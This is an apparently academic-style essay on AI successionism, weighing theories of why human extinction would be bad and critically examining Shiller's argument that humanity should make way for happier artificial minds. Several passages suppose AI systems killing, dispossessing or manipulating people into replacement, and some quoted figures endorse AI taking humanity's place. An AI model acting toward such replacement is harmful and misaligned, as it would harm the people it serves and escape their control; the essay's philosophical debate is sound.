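# Should fear of human extinction count against creating AI successors?

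## What is the dispute, and why would human extinction be bad?

AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Its supporters, who include some AI researchers, philosophers and technology investors, expect AI systems to replace us as the leading intelligent life on Earth. Many of them regard the fear of human extinction as a selfish or mistaken reason for not building such systems. Their opponents think human extinction would be a grave loss, or think the risk is serious enough to demand caution regardless of how good the successors might be. "Human extinction" here means the end of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not anything comes after it. Philosophers were already arguing about human extinction in the nineteenth century, and much of the present dispute relies on arguments that people developed without machines in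 mind.

In September 2025, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel, who was there, described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could just be a tool for human beings, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that most people in the room would disagree. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the big AI companies said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

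On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, and the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) records in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that others did too.

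The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and Musk's other statements don't imply that he wants them to. He had used the same image to express a worry in an August 2014 tweet, quoted at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, which hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the October post as recasting that warning, and said he still had concerns about AI safety. In a podcast interview of 1 December 2026, published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk allowed that humans might be only a boot program for something greater, but he put himself on "team human" and hoped that superintelligent AI would look after us.

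Faggella's position is clearer. According to an account of another of his gatherings, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he wants an intelligence so much more powerful and wise than us that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself" in humanity's place. In remarks that appear in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

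### What "fear" means here

People in this dispute use "fear" to mean at least three things, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others. Fear can be a feeling, the dread of picturing a world with nobody in it. It can be a judgement that something of value is at stake. It can also be a reason for precaution, namely that a terrible result is likely enough, and would be hard enough to undo, that we ought to go slowly or not at all.

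Fear of extinction can mean a feeling of dread, a judgement that extinction would be bad, or a precaution against causing it, and a person can have one without the others. A safety engineer may feel no dread and still refuse to switch on a machine that has a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone. Someone else may dread the thought of the last human dying in bed a thousand years from now, and decide on reflection that nothing bad would have happened. So when a successionist calls the fear of extinction selfish, we need to know which fear they mean. The charge might fit the feeling, or the judgement if it amounts to "my kind should have the future because it is mine". It doesn't apply to the precaution, since someone who would be delighted by wise and happy successors can still doubt that the next system a laboratory builds will be one.

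Whether a good AI successor would make human extinction acceptable is a separate question from whether we have reason to expect a good one. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that we should make way for artificial beings with better lives than ours. His argument addresses the first question but gives no reason to think that such beings are coming. Theories of why extinction would be bad also address the first question, and they differ far more than one might expect.

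### Four outcomes

It helps to have some definite cases to try the theories on. Four will do.

- *Coexistence*: humans and advanced AI both continue.
- *Peaceful replacement*: humans die out without killing or coercion, and AI with good lives follows.
- *Forced replacement*: AI systems, or people using them, kill or dispossess humans against their will, and AI with good lives follows.
- *Extinction without worthy successors*: humans die out, and whatever follows has no lives or aims of value.

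Coexistence could mean that AI stays a tool, as Carson hopes, or that AI systems run everything and care for the people who live on. Torres describes a plan of the second kind, from a document called *AI 2040*, in which humanity willingly hands all its power to "virtuous" superintelligent systems. That would be full succession, because AI would have taken over the leading place, but it wouldn't require human extinction. Wanting AI to lead the way into space is therefore not in itself a reason for humans to go extinct.

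Peaceful replacement could happen if a superintelligent system persuaded people, by honest argument, not to have children, and after 120 years no humans were left. Not everyone would have to agree. A birth rate below replacement would be enough if it lasted long enough, and nobody would have to choose the end of the species as such. The case is harder to classify, and starts to look like forced replacement, if the system wins people over by manipulation that they would resent if they understood it. Killing people instantly, without pain or warning, would still be forced replacement, because the absence of suffering doesn't make it voluntary.

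Extinction without worthy successors could happen in different ways. Humans might die in a war with machines that then cover the planet with factories that benefit no one, or they might dwindle peacefully while unfeeling software keeps the infrastructure running. On some theories this difference is crucial, and on others it hardly matters.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process by which humanity dies out, and being extinct is the state afterwards, in which no humans exist. The same distinction applies to a single person, who may fear the pain of dying but not mind the thought of being dead, or may mind both.

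Nearly everyone, including most people who think the planet would be better off without us, agrees that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether it would be bad for any further reason. Kellis and Torres (2025) illustrate this disagreement with two imaginary worlds in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* World A contains 11 billion people and World B contains 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Is the outcome worse in World B? And if one man, Tom, caused both catastrophes, did he commit an additional wrong in World B?

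Everything that happens to the dead is the same in the two worlds, so whoever answers yes must find the extra badness in being extinct. Philosophers' answers fall into three families:

- On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Tom did nothing extra wrong.
- On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is a loss in its own right, beyond the harm done in going extinct. World B is worse, perhaps enormously worse.
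- On a *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than humanity's continuing to exist.

A graph can show the difference, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the badness of the catastrophe on the vertical axis. For nearly everyone, the line rises as more people die. At the death of the last person, the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, the pro-extinctionist's turns down, and the further-loss theorist's jumps upward by an amount that depends on how much good the future would have held.

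Kellis and Torres stipulate that humanity leaves no successors in World B, which makes theirs a test of the bleakest of the four outcomes. Change the stipulation, and suppose that a population of AI minds with excellent lives inherits World B. Is it still worse than World A? Most of the dispute over AI successors is about how to answer that. (Some writers use "humanity" widely enough to include intelligent machines that descend from us, in which case they would deny that World B had suffered an extinction at all. That changes the word and leaves the ten billion dead where they were.)

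### If only the dying counts

The simplest argument for an equivalence view is that once we are all gone, no one is left to be worse off, and if nobody is harmed, nothing bad has happened. This argument relies on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Jan Narveson concluded in 1967 that if people freely decide to have no children, that isn't bad even if the species ends, and so we have no duty to keep humanity going.

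Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar place by a different road. She lists four reasons why someone might think extinction wrong:

1. Millions of people who might have lived would never be born.
2. Civilisation would end, and rational life with it.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. There would be psychological traumas of several kinds.

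She then asks which of these a contractualist can accept. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on whether we could justify it to each person. Roughly, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and the objection must be about what the principle would mean for a person, rather than for the universe at large. Pain, early death and trauma are all grounds for such an objection. The loss of civilisation by itself is not, because no particular person can complain of it. Nor is the prevention of births, since the people who are never born are not there to complain. Only reasons 3 and 4 remain, and no one could reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction with no unwanted effect on the people living at the time.

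Reason 4 is stronger than it looks. In ordinary disasters people can console one another that the world will go on, but in an extinction they would lose that consolation. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows a sole survivor, Lionel Verney, whose loneliness has no prospect of relief. Samuel Scheffler has argued that merely knowing the end was approaching would remove much of the value from the lives of those still here. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but even he allows that the last generation might be so wretched as to justify having some more children in order to phase humanity out gradually. So an equivalence theorist can call a peaceful replacement harmless only if the last people are not in despair. AI successors might help with that, since capable machines could grow food and nurse the old as the population dwindled.

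Extinction could be bad even if it wronged no one. Finneron-Burns asks what could make extinction wrong, and contractualism is a theory of what people owe to one another. One can consistently hold that a generation that chose to have no children wronged no one and that the resulting extinction was terrible, just as an owner might be entitled to burn a great library whose loss would still be terrible. Equivalence views about badness therefore need a separate argument, usually the person-affecting view.

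Another is the exclusion of possible people. The contractualist test does not itself settle who counts as "somebody". If a contractualist let the never-born object to a principle under which they would never exist, reason 1 would apply again. But this would not obviously help defenders of humanity. If a human who might have lived has a claim to exist, it is hard to see why an AI who might have lived, with a life at least as good, would have none, and there could be far more such AIs.

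The last concerns death. Equivalence theorists count early death among the harms of going extinct, which is how they can condemn killing everyone instantly and painlessly. But Epicurus held that death does not harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him could not object to instant annihilation on the victims' behalf. Most people will take that as a reason to reject Epicurus. Yet his argument is clearly similar to the argument that being extinct harms nobody, and anyone who uses that argument against further-loss views needs to explain why Epicurus's fails. The best available reply is that early death deprives an actual person of years she would have had, whereas being extinct deprives no actual person of anything.

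Equivalence theorists still worry about AI. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that being extinct would itself be bad, but they want doctors to do more to prevent extinction because the most likely ways of going extinct are violent and involuntary. They add that a long future for humanity would be good if the lives in it were worth living. This is compatible with their doubt that being extinct would be bad only if something can be good without its absence being bad.

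### If the absence counts too

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Everyone will agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the bigger difference is between peace and 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent was very much bigger.

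About 8.3 billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99 per cent of them would kill 8.2 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 83 million more. But only the first war would leave survivors who could rebuild. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people would be still to come if our species lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and an average life of 100 years. That is about 60,000 times the number who would die in the 99 per cent war. The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover, that humanity would last the ten million years, and that the lives in them would be worth living. Someone who accepts all that and thinks each of those lives adds to the value of the world will find Parfit's answer hard to resist.

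The clearest theory of this kind is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter whose it is. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw a startling consequence of this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). One person's celibacy is not wrong, but a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The refusal would involve no violence, so the crime would consist entirely in the loss of the lives that would have followed.

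That is a strong claim, and Kellis and Torres describe a troubling way it could be used. If birth rates fell low enough to threaten the species, health workers who held a further-loss view might feel compelled to keep people from getting contraceptives. A further-loss theorist can answer that people's rights limit what we may do to secure even an enormous good, but that principle is separate from the further-loss view and has to be added to it.

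For the question of AI successors, the important words in the definition of the total view are "whoever has it". Let *G* stand for the harm done in going extinct, *L* for the well-being that future humans would have enjoyed, and *S* for the well-being of the AI successors who take their place. An equivalence theorist measures the badness of extinction by *G* alone. On the total view, the net loss when AI replaces a purely human future is

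*G* + *L* − *S*.

In a peaceful replacement, *G* is zero or close to it, so successors who enjoy as much well-being as we would have enjoyed make up for the whole loss. In a forced replacement, *S* must also make up for the killing, but that adds little to the total. On Sagan's figures, killing everyone alive would end 8.3 billion lives, while 500 trillion future lives would be lost. Even if we count each death as the loss of an entire life, *G* is less than 0.002% of *L*. On the total view, then, even the murder of every human being would leave the world better on balance if the successors had just 0.002% more well-being than humanity's whole future would have held.

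Later estimates of the lives at stake are much larger than Sagan's 500 trillion, but they are even less useful for defending humanity against replacement by AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an estimate of at least 10^58 lives, counting digital people who run on computers spread across the reachable universe. The largest estimates of what we would lose by dying out are therefore mostly estimates of the well-being of beings outside our species. By that measure, an AI civilisation that filled the same computers with equally good lives would lose nothing.

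The formula compares replacement with a future that has humans but no AI minds, so it leaves out coexistence, in which there would be both. A total view favours replacement over coexistence only if the world would contain more well-being without humans than with them, for instance because humans used up energy and matter from which AI minds could get more well-being. That may be true, but it is a claim about resources, and it doesn't follow from the successors having wonderful lives.

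Many philosophers reject the total view on other grounds. Owen Clifton gives two objections in the abstract of a recent paper, posted by Queen's University. First, many think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. Second, the total view gives the wrong answer about which futures are worth having. A big enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing a utopia seems terrible in a way that losing a dystopia does not. Both objections also apply to AI. If quantity alone can't make a dystopia worth saving, it can't make a vast population of barely contented programs a fit replacement for us.

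Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity would better explain why extinction is bad. Jonathan Bennett suggested that an early end would leave important business unfinished, and *Unfinished Business* develops this suggestion as an alternative to any view that the loss consists in forgone welfare. Hans Jonas thought that morality depends on human beings for its place in the physical world, because they are the only creatures that we know of who can take responsibility for what they do. Günther Anders wrote that extinction would bring the dead a second death, because no one would be left to remember them.

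AI successors might make good some of the supposed losses from human extinction. Machines that took responsibility for their actions would preserve Jonas's foothold. Machines that cared for our archives might spare the dead their second death, though a stored record is not quite the same as a remembered person. Bennett's unfinished business is harder for an AI to take over. An AI might well complete a theory of physics, but it is unclear whether that would finish our business, just as a novel that a stranger completes after the novelist's death may not be hers. World peace and the brotherhood of man, which one writer put on the list in 1971, seem impossible to finish on behalf of people who no longer exist.

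Human extinction may also involve losses that no successor could make good. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo describes a recent group of theorists who think our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from humanity's "final" value, meaning its value for its own sake. If humanity has such value, a world that replaces it with something equally happy has still lost something, just as a museum loses something when it swaps a Vermeer for a different painting of the same price. The label "further-loss" therefore covers both impartial theorists, who care about goods that could exist anywhere, and theorists who care about goods tied to us.

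James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thinks the impartial version is a mistake. Humanity will end eventually, and Lenman argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when, because an early end would not spoil any grand story of the species or defeat any higher purpose. Our concern is instead local and personal. People want successors who will think about them and their work after they are gone, much as they want children to whom they can leave something they value. Lenman regards this wish as respectable and thinks it can be central to a good life, but it becomes unhealthy when someone insists on having descendants no matter what those descendants will suffer.

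Believers in the total view say that later extinction is better because it allows more good lives. This assumes that more good lives make the world better, which people deny when they say we have no reason to make happy people. The dispute about timing therefore repeats an existing disagreement. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds Lenman convincing about the impersonal standpoint. Cholbi, chiefly criticizing Scheffler, argues that the hope that humanity will continue may be more widely available than accounts like Scheffler's suggest, and doesn't depend on one particular outlook. He also applies this criticism to Lenman's claim that extinction is bad only from a "generation-centered perspective".

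If Lenman is right, the judgement contained in the fear of extinction is more modest than Parfit supposed. It concerns what we, living now, have reason to want for the people and things we care about, not how good the universe is overall. In one respect this makes the fear harder to dislodge, because pointing to a greater total of value elsewhere doesn't address it.

### If the absence would be better

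Pro-extinctionists think our being extinct would be better than our continuing to exist. Some, following Arthur Schopenhauer, think life is bad by nature because it alternates between need and boredom. Others think life merely happens to be bad for too many people, and point to the hundreds of millions who do not have enough to eat. Still others, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", want people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere.

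Hardly any pro-extinctionists recommend killing. Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and thinks that only dying-extinction, brought about by people choosing not to have children, is morally acceptable. There are exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for engineered plagues. But most pro-extinctionists think a massacre would be as dreadful as anyone else does, and disagree with other people only about whether the absence of humans afterward would be bad.

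Kellis and Torres count technologists who endorse the near-term replacement of our species by intelligent machines as pro-extinctionists. This is fair, since such people think it would be better if there were AI and no *Homo sapiens*. But their aims differ from those of other pro-extinctionists. Benatar wants suffering to stop, whereas a successionist at Faggella's symposium wants more experience in the universe, and greater bliss than we could ever dream of. If a successor AI is conscious and can suffer, Benatar's argument implies that replacing eight billion people with trillions of such minds would be a catastrophe, even though the end of human suffering would be a mercy. An environmentalist's view of the replacement would depend on how much of the biosphere the data centres needed. A technologist who merely finds replacement acceptable, provided that nothing of value is lost, is not a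 pro-extinctionist in the defined sense but an impartial further-loss theorist who believes that the successors will make up the loss.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the verdict each family implies for each outcome. Further-loss views get two rows because their verdicts depend on whether the goods lost are impartial or tied to humanity. The pro-extinctionist row is for someone who, like Benatar, objects to suffering.

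| | Coexistence | Peaceful replacement | Forced replacement | Extinction without worthy successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Fine, if the people in it fare well | Not bad, unless the last generations suffer | Very bad, because of the deaths and suffering | As bad as the manner of dying; not bad if voluntary and painless |
| **Further-loss, impartial (total view)** | Good; best unless humans crowd out greater well-being | No net loss if the successors' well-being matches what humans would have had | The killing is a great harm, which enough successor well-being could outweigh | The worst of the four, however gently it came about |
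| **Further-loss, tied to humanity** | The best of the four | A real loss, which good successors make up only in part | The killing, plus the loss of humanity | The killing, if any, plus the loss of humanity and of all that might have followed |
| **Pro-extinctionist (suffering)** | Worse than a peaceful, empty ending | Good that humans have gone; bad if the successors can suffer | An atrocity, though human suffering then ends | The best ending if voluntary; an atrocity if violent |

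The rows for the equivalence view and the total view are the surprising ones. Extinction is worst on the total view, yet this is also the view on which good AI successors can fully make up for the loss. Those who warn most urgently about the 500 trillion may therefore have no objection left once such successors are ready. Equivalence theorists think extinction would be much less bad, but they deny that the successors' happiness could make up for a massacre. On the person-affecting reasoning that usually lies behind their view, bringing happy beings into existence benefits nobody and does not undo the harm to the people who died. However, equivalence theorists can't object to a peaceful replacement that leaves the last people content. Of the four rows, only the one for goods tied to humanity yields a standing objection to such a replacement, whatever the successors are like. Lenman's personal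 concern may yield another, depending on whether an AI could be the kind of successor people want.

Judging one outcome better than another doesn't by itself settle what anyone may do. Someone can accept the total view, agree that a world of flourishing AI minds would be better than ours, and still hold that it is wrong to kill people to get it. The total view ranks outcomes, and concluding that the killing is permissible takes a further principle, that we should always bring about the best outcome. People who accept the total view but not this principle could limit themselves to peaceful replacement.

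They would also have to be right about *S*. If the systems that come after us have no experiences and no aims worth having, then *S* is zero, and the apparent replacement is extinction without worthy successors. On the total view, being wrong about *S* in this way means losing everything rather than nothing.

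## Is it selfish to fear being replaced by beings with better lives?

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that if our successors would have experiences and aims worth having, and much better lives than ours, we ought to let our species die out and leave the planet's resources to them. He begins with people who worry that machines cleverer than we are will be hard to predict and control, and so might wipe us out. "There is something selfish about this fear," he writes, and he suggests that the responsible course may be to engineer our own extinction. His argument is short, and he states its premises explicitly enough that readers who dislike the conclusion can look for the premise they reject.

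### The argument

With its steps numbered, it goes like this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to avoid giving them the vices that afflict human beings.
3. *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*: we should not improve our own well-being at a comparatively far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those future beings will be.
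4. There is no good reason to accept premise 3 and reject its positive counterpart.
5. So we should accept the *Future Beneficence Principle*: we should make the lives of future generations greatly better whenever the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice affects who they will be.
6. Human lives fall well short of the best possible, and well-designed artificial lives would come much closer.
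7. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, effort and raw materials that keep humans alive would do more good if we spent them on artificial creatures.
8. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.
9. *Artificial Replacement Thesis*: once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and a more efficient use of resources, we should engineer the extinction of the human race in order to create and sustain them.

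Premise 1 covers consciousness, happiness, love, creativity and whatever freedom of the will we have. Shiller admits that consciousness is the controversial one and defends it only in a footnote. He argues that engineers are already copying the functions of neurons with some success, and that since neurons control what we do, the right arrangement of artificial ones should behave as we do. He leaves open whether it would also feel anything, though he thinks there would be considerable pressure to say yes. That is a large separate question, and the moral argument is worth following on the assumption that the answer is yes.

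He supports premise 2 by appealing to evolution, which selected traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We age, our joints hurt, we want things we can't have, and we are cruel to outsiders for no good reason. A designer could make an intelligent being without any of these faults.

Shiller assumes that the builders of a superhuman AI will get the traits they choose. The people he begins with fear that nobody can control such an AI, so the charge of selfishness doesn't apply to them. His argument applies only once that problem is solved, and the charge can fit only those who would still object to being replaced then.

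The two Future principles contain the clause about "who those future beings will be" because of what philosophers call the nonidentity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, and therefore which people are born. If we go on heating the planet, a woman who lives through the floods of 2150 can't complain that we made her worse off, because she would never have existed under a cleaner policy. Most people think we would still be acting wrongly. The Nonmaleficence Principle states that conviction, and Shiller wants to show that anyone who holds it has already accepted more than they realise.

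Shiller also draws on Julian Savulescu's argument in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that couples should select, of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. Savulescu had genetic testing in mind, but Shiller asks why the choice should be limited to biological children. If an artificial child would have a better life than any biological one, the same reasoning seems to favour the artificial child. Shiller thinks it is morally irrelevant whether a child is made of silicon or conceived biologically.

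Extending the principle to AI successors is a bigger step than it looks. As Savulescu and Guy Kahane (2008) state it, the principle applies to couples who have decided to have a child, and it ranks that couple's possible children. It does not require anyone to forgo a child to free resources for someone else's creation. Shiller's own reason for not relying on the principle alone is that he cares about every generation after the switch, not just the next one. If the result were a perpetual utopia, the advantages would keep accruing and the case for switching would be stronger.

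Émile Torres, whose *Should Humanity Go Extinct?* (*The Journal of Value Inquiry*, 2025) covers the arguments for both traditional and Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism, calls projects of this sort "digital eugenics". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) distinguishes two forms, replacing our species with separate, autonomous AIs and uploading ourselves to computers. The name suits an argument that descends from embryo selection, but it doesn't identify a false premise. Much of what made historical eugenics monstrous was compulsion, and Shiller says that his proposal doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it or call for anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end through generational replacement, or dwindle away with each generation much smaller than the last. He considers replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to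 do as a species" rather than a strict duty, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children.

### One stock of resources, five ways to use it

The invented figures below help show what must be true for the argument to work. They assume that a fixed stock of land, energy and materials could support any one of the listed populations for a generation. Well-being runs from 0, for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, to 100, for the best possible life.

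| Use of the resources | Population | Well-being each | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion | 60 | 600 billion | 60 |
| Flourishing AIs only | 40 billion | 90 | 3,600 billion | 90 |
| 1% to humans, 99% to flourishing AIs | 0.1 billion humans, 39.6 billion AIs | 60 and 90 | 3,570 billion | 89.9 |
| Crowded AIs | 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 billion | 10 |
| A few splendid AIs | 4 billion | 90 | 360 billion | 90 |

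On the total view, the outcome with 40 billion flourishing AIs is six times as good as the one with 10 billion humans. The AI outcome is also better on the average view, which ranks outcomes by well-being per person, because the AIs average 90 and the humans 60. So far, Shiller's conclusion seems to hold on both views.

The last two rows rank differently by total and average well-being. Total well-being is higher with 100 billion crowded AIs than with humanity, though each AI has only a sixth of a human's well-being. Average well-being is higher with four billion splendid AIs than with humanity, though the total is much lower. Shiller doesn't have to choose between the two measures, because the Artificial Replacement Thesis applies only to creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently. The crowded AIs don't have better lives than ours, and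 the splendid AIs don't use resources more efficiently. Shiller also declines to say why we should care about the future. Perhaps we have reason to produce as many very well-off people as we can, or to make sure that whoever exists is as well off as possible.

Someone with a person-affecting view can't use either column. If we keep the 10 billion humans, the 40 billion AIs never exist, so they aren't worse off. If we choose the AIs, the future humans never exist, and they aren't worse off either. Only the effects on people who are already alive count. Suppose eight billion of them would lose two points each, because they wanted children and had none, or because it hurt to watch their own kind dwindle. On the total view, this loss of 16 billion points hardly matters against a gain of 3,000 billion. On the person-affecting view, it is the only thing that matters, and it makes replacement worse.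 If AI nurses and companions instead made the living happier by two points each, replacement would be better, regardless of how happy the successors were.

### Imperfection, improvement and variety

Shiller answers three objections, each from someone willing to grant that the technology will work.

One argument is that imperfection is good for us. A life in which we got whatever we wanted might be happy but meaningless, and perhaps overcoming something is worthwhile only if we might fail. Gwen Bradford's *The Value of Achievements* (2013), which Shiller cites, presents a theory on which achievements owe their value to their difficulty. Shiller grants much of this, but replies that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be rash or prone to cancer, and nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency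 more later. If some imperfections do help, designers could include them by building creatures that die, have gambling problems, or look for romantic love and mostly fail to find it because of their neurotic insecurities.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that some mixture of hardships would be better than ours. Finding that mixture would require a correct theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. A designer with the wrong theory would make the same mistake in billions of lives at once. That is a reason to be modest about how much better the artificial lives would be, but not a reason to think that evolution happened to produce the best mixture.

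The next objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. Medicine might cure ageing, and genetic changes might make us kinder. This route attracts people who find replacement repugnant. *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, an online essay, accepts a very gradual improvement of humanity that each generation endorses, but rejects plans to sterilise or kill family members and replace them with smarter, kinder, happier people. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to fix, genes and environment interact in extremely complex ways, and artificial intelligence is progressing much faster than cures for our emotional troubles.

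He adds that even if we could perfect human beings just as quickly, they would still need a lot of food and space, and the same resources could support more artificial creatures. In the example, ten billion perfected humans at 90 points each would have lives exactly as good as the AIs'. The only remaining reason for replacement would be that there could be 40 billion AIs, not that their lives would be better. That is an argument from the total view, or something close to it. The Future Beneficence Principle doesn't obviously support it, because improving the well-being of future generations is different from making those generations larger.

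Curing ageing would also let humans stop having human children without going extinct. Torres (2020), in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, describes a position that opposes procreation but not human survival, because a last generation could use life-extension technology to live indefinitely. That generation could follow Shiller's advice about which children to have, by making only artificial ones, and still stay alive.

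The last of the three objections is about diversity. We want gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales to survive, even though their lives may be less valuable than an average human's, and perhaps humans also add something to the world by being different. Shiller agrees that a planet full of identical blissful machines would have lost something. But artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just for the sake of variety. If natural diversity is what matters, humans have done it enormous harm, and we could support a large artificial population on part of the Earth and return the rest to nature.

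The offer to nature conflicts with one of his own footnotes, which mentions a stronger thesis that he considers about as plausible as the original: we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures too. Wild animals suffer enormously, and optimal lives would be better than theirs. But if we eradicated them, there would be no gorillas for us to resemble and no wilderness to restore. A defender of replacement can't use both the suffering of animals as a reason to clear the Earth and the return of wild nature as a selling point.

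In his final reply on diversity, he concedes that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. He thinks that if a species has value in itself, a token quantity probably secures all of that value, and he cites Thomas Hurka's *Value and Population Size* (1983). Hurka opens with Aquinas's remark that an angel is better than a stone, but it doesn't follow that two angels are better than one angel and one stone. Humans are the stone in this comparison, so it supports keeping some of us even if our successors are better.

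### From not harming to making happy

Most people who reject the Artificial Replacement Thesis will want to reject the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller tries to show that it is hard to defend a duty not to worsen the future without also accepting a duty to improve it. One possible defense is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but he finds that distinction highly suspect. Another is that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But when our choices decide who exists, there is usually no particular person whose well-being we raise or lower. We bring about one population or another, and a reason to avoid the worse one looks like a reason to choose the better one.

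He also argues that benefits in the far future must have some weight. Almost any large policy will lead to some harm in the far future and some good. If the harms counted against it and the benefits didn't count in its favour, we could hardly do anything.

Jan Narveson would reply that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people, an idea that already counted against the total view. Philosophers pair this neutrality with a strong reason not to create someone who would be miserable, and call the pair the procreation asymmetry. In *On Maximising Happiness* (1978), Jonathan Bennett explains the asymmetry by arguing that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will suffer, whereas no actual person goes without anything if we don't create a happy one.

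The asymmetry also gives an answer to the argument from mixed effects. Happiness can make up for suffering when both occur, making a policy with good and bad results acceptable on balance, even if there is no reason to create happiness where nobody would otherwise have existed. A surgeon may inflict pain because the patient's recovery makes up for it, but it doesn't follow that we should create more patients so that more people recover.

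The asymmetry weakens Shiller's argument less than one might hope in the simplest kind of case. Suppose the next generation will contain ten billion beings whatever we do, and the only question is whether they are humans at 60 or AIs at 90. Many people who feel no obligation to create happy people still think that, if we are going to create someone, we should prefer the one with the better life. They would then have some reason to choose the AIs. But the asymmetry does count against the case for creating the 30 billion additional AIs in the example, and against the claim that there has to be a next generation of any kind.

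That combination of views has an awkward consequence. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child whose life would be at 60, or a different child whose life would be at 90. If the better-off child is impossible, they may have the child at 60 or none. If the better-off child is possible, having the child at 60 is wrong but having none is still fine, even though nothing about that child or about childlessness has changed. Ben Bradley argues in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2013) that the procreation asymmetry is incompatible with a plausible principle of independence, which says roughly that adding an option shouldn't change how the existing ones compare. Stuart Rachels reviews the main arguments on each side in *Is It Good to Make Happy People?* (1998) and concludes in favour of creating happy people. Molly Gardner argues in *Beneficence and Procreation* (2016) that we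 can have a reason of beneficence towards a person to bring that person into existence. Narveson's slogan therefore has respectable opponents, but it remains very hard to believe that a childless couple is ignoring the claims of the happy children they might have had.

Shiller does not discuss another way to accept nonmaleficence and resist beneficence. Maybe wrecking the climate is wrong because it leaves people hungry and flooded, and we owe it to whoever comes after us not to leave them below a decent level of wellbeing. A human child at 60 is comfortably above that level, so we do nobody an injustice by having her when we could have built an AI at 90. This view also has a drawback, since it implies that a generation that squandered a paradise for trivial fun, and so brought its successors down from 90 to 60, would have broken no duty. Many people will think it had, but many of them will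 find that implication easier to accept than the claim that our own extinction would be decent. If so, premise 4 is false.

### Extinction, or just fewer of us?

The principle applies only if the burden on the last generations is small. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans must feel anguish, despair or loneliness, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. He may be right, but he gives no evidence that artificial progeny would console people for the end of their own kind. Scheffler gives a reason to doubt it when he suggests that merely knowing the end is near would take much of the value out of people's lives. The burden also falls on everyone who wanted a human child and went without.

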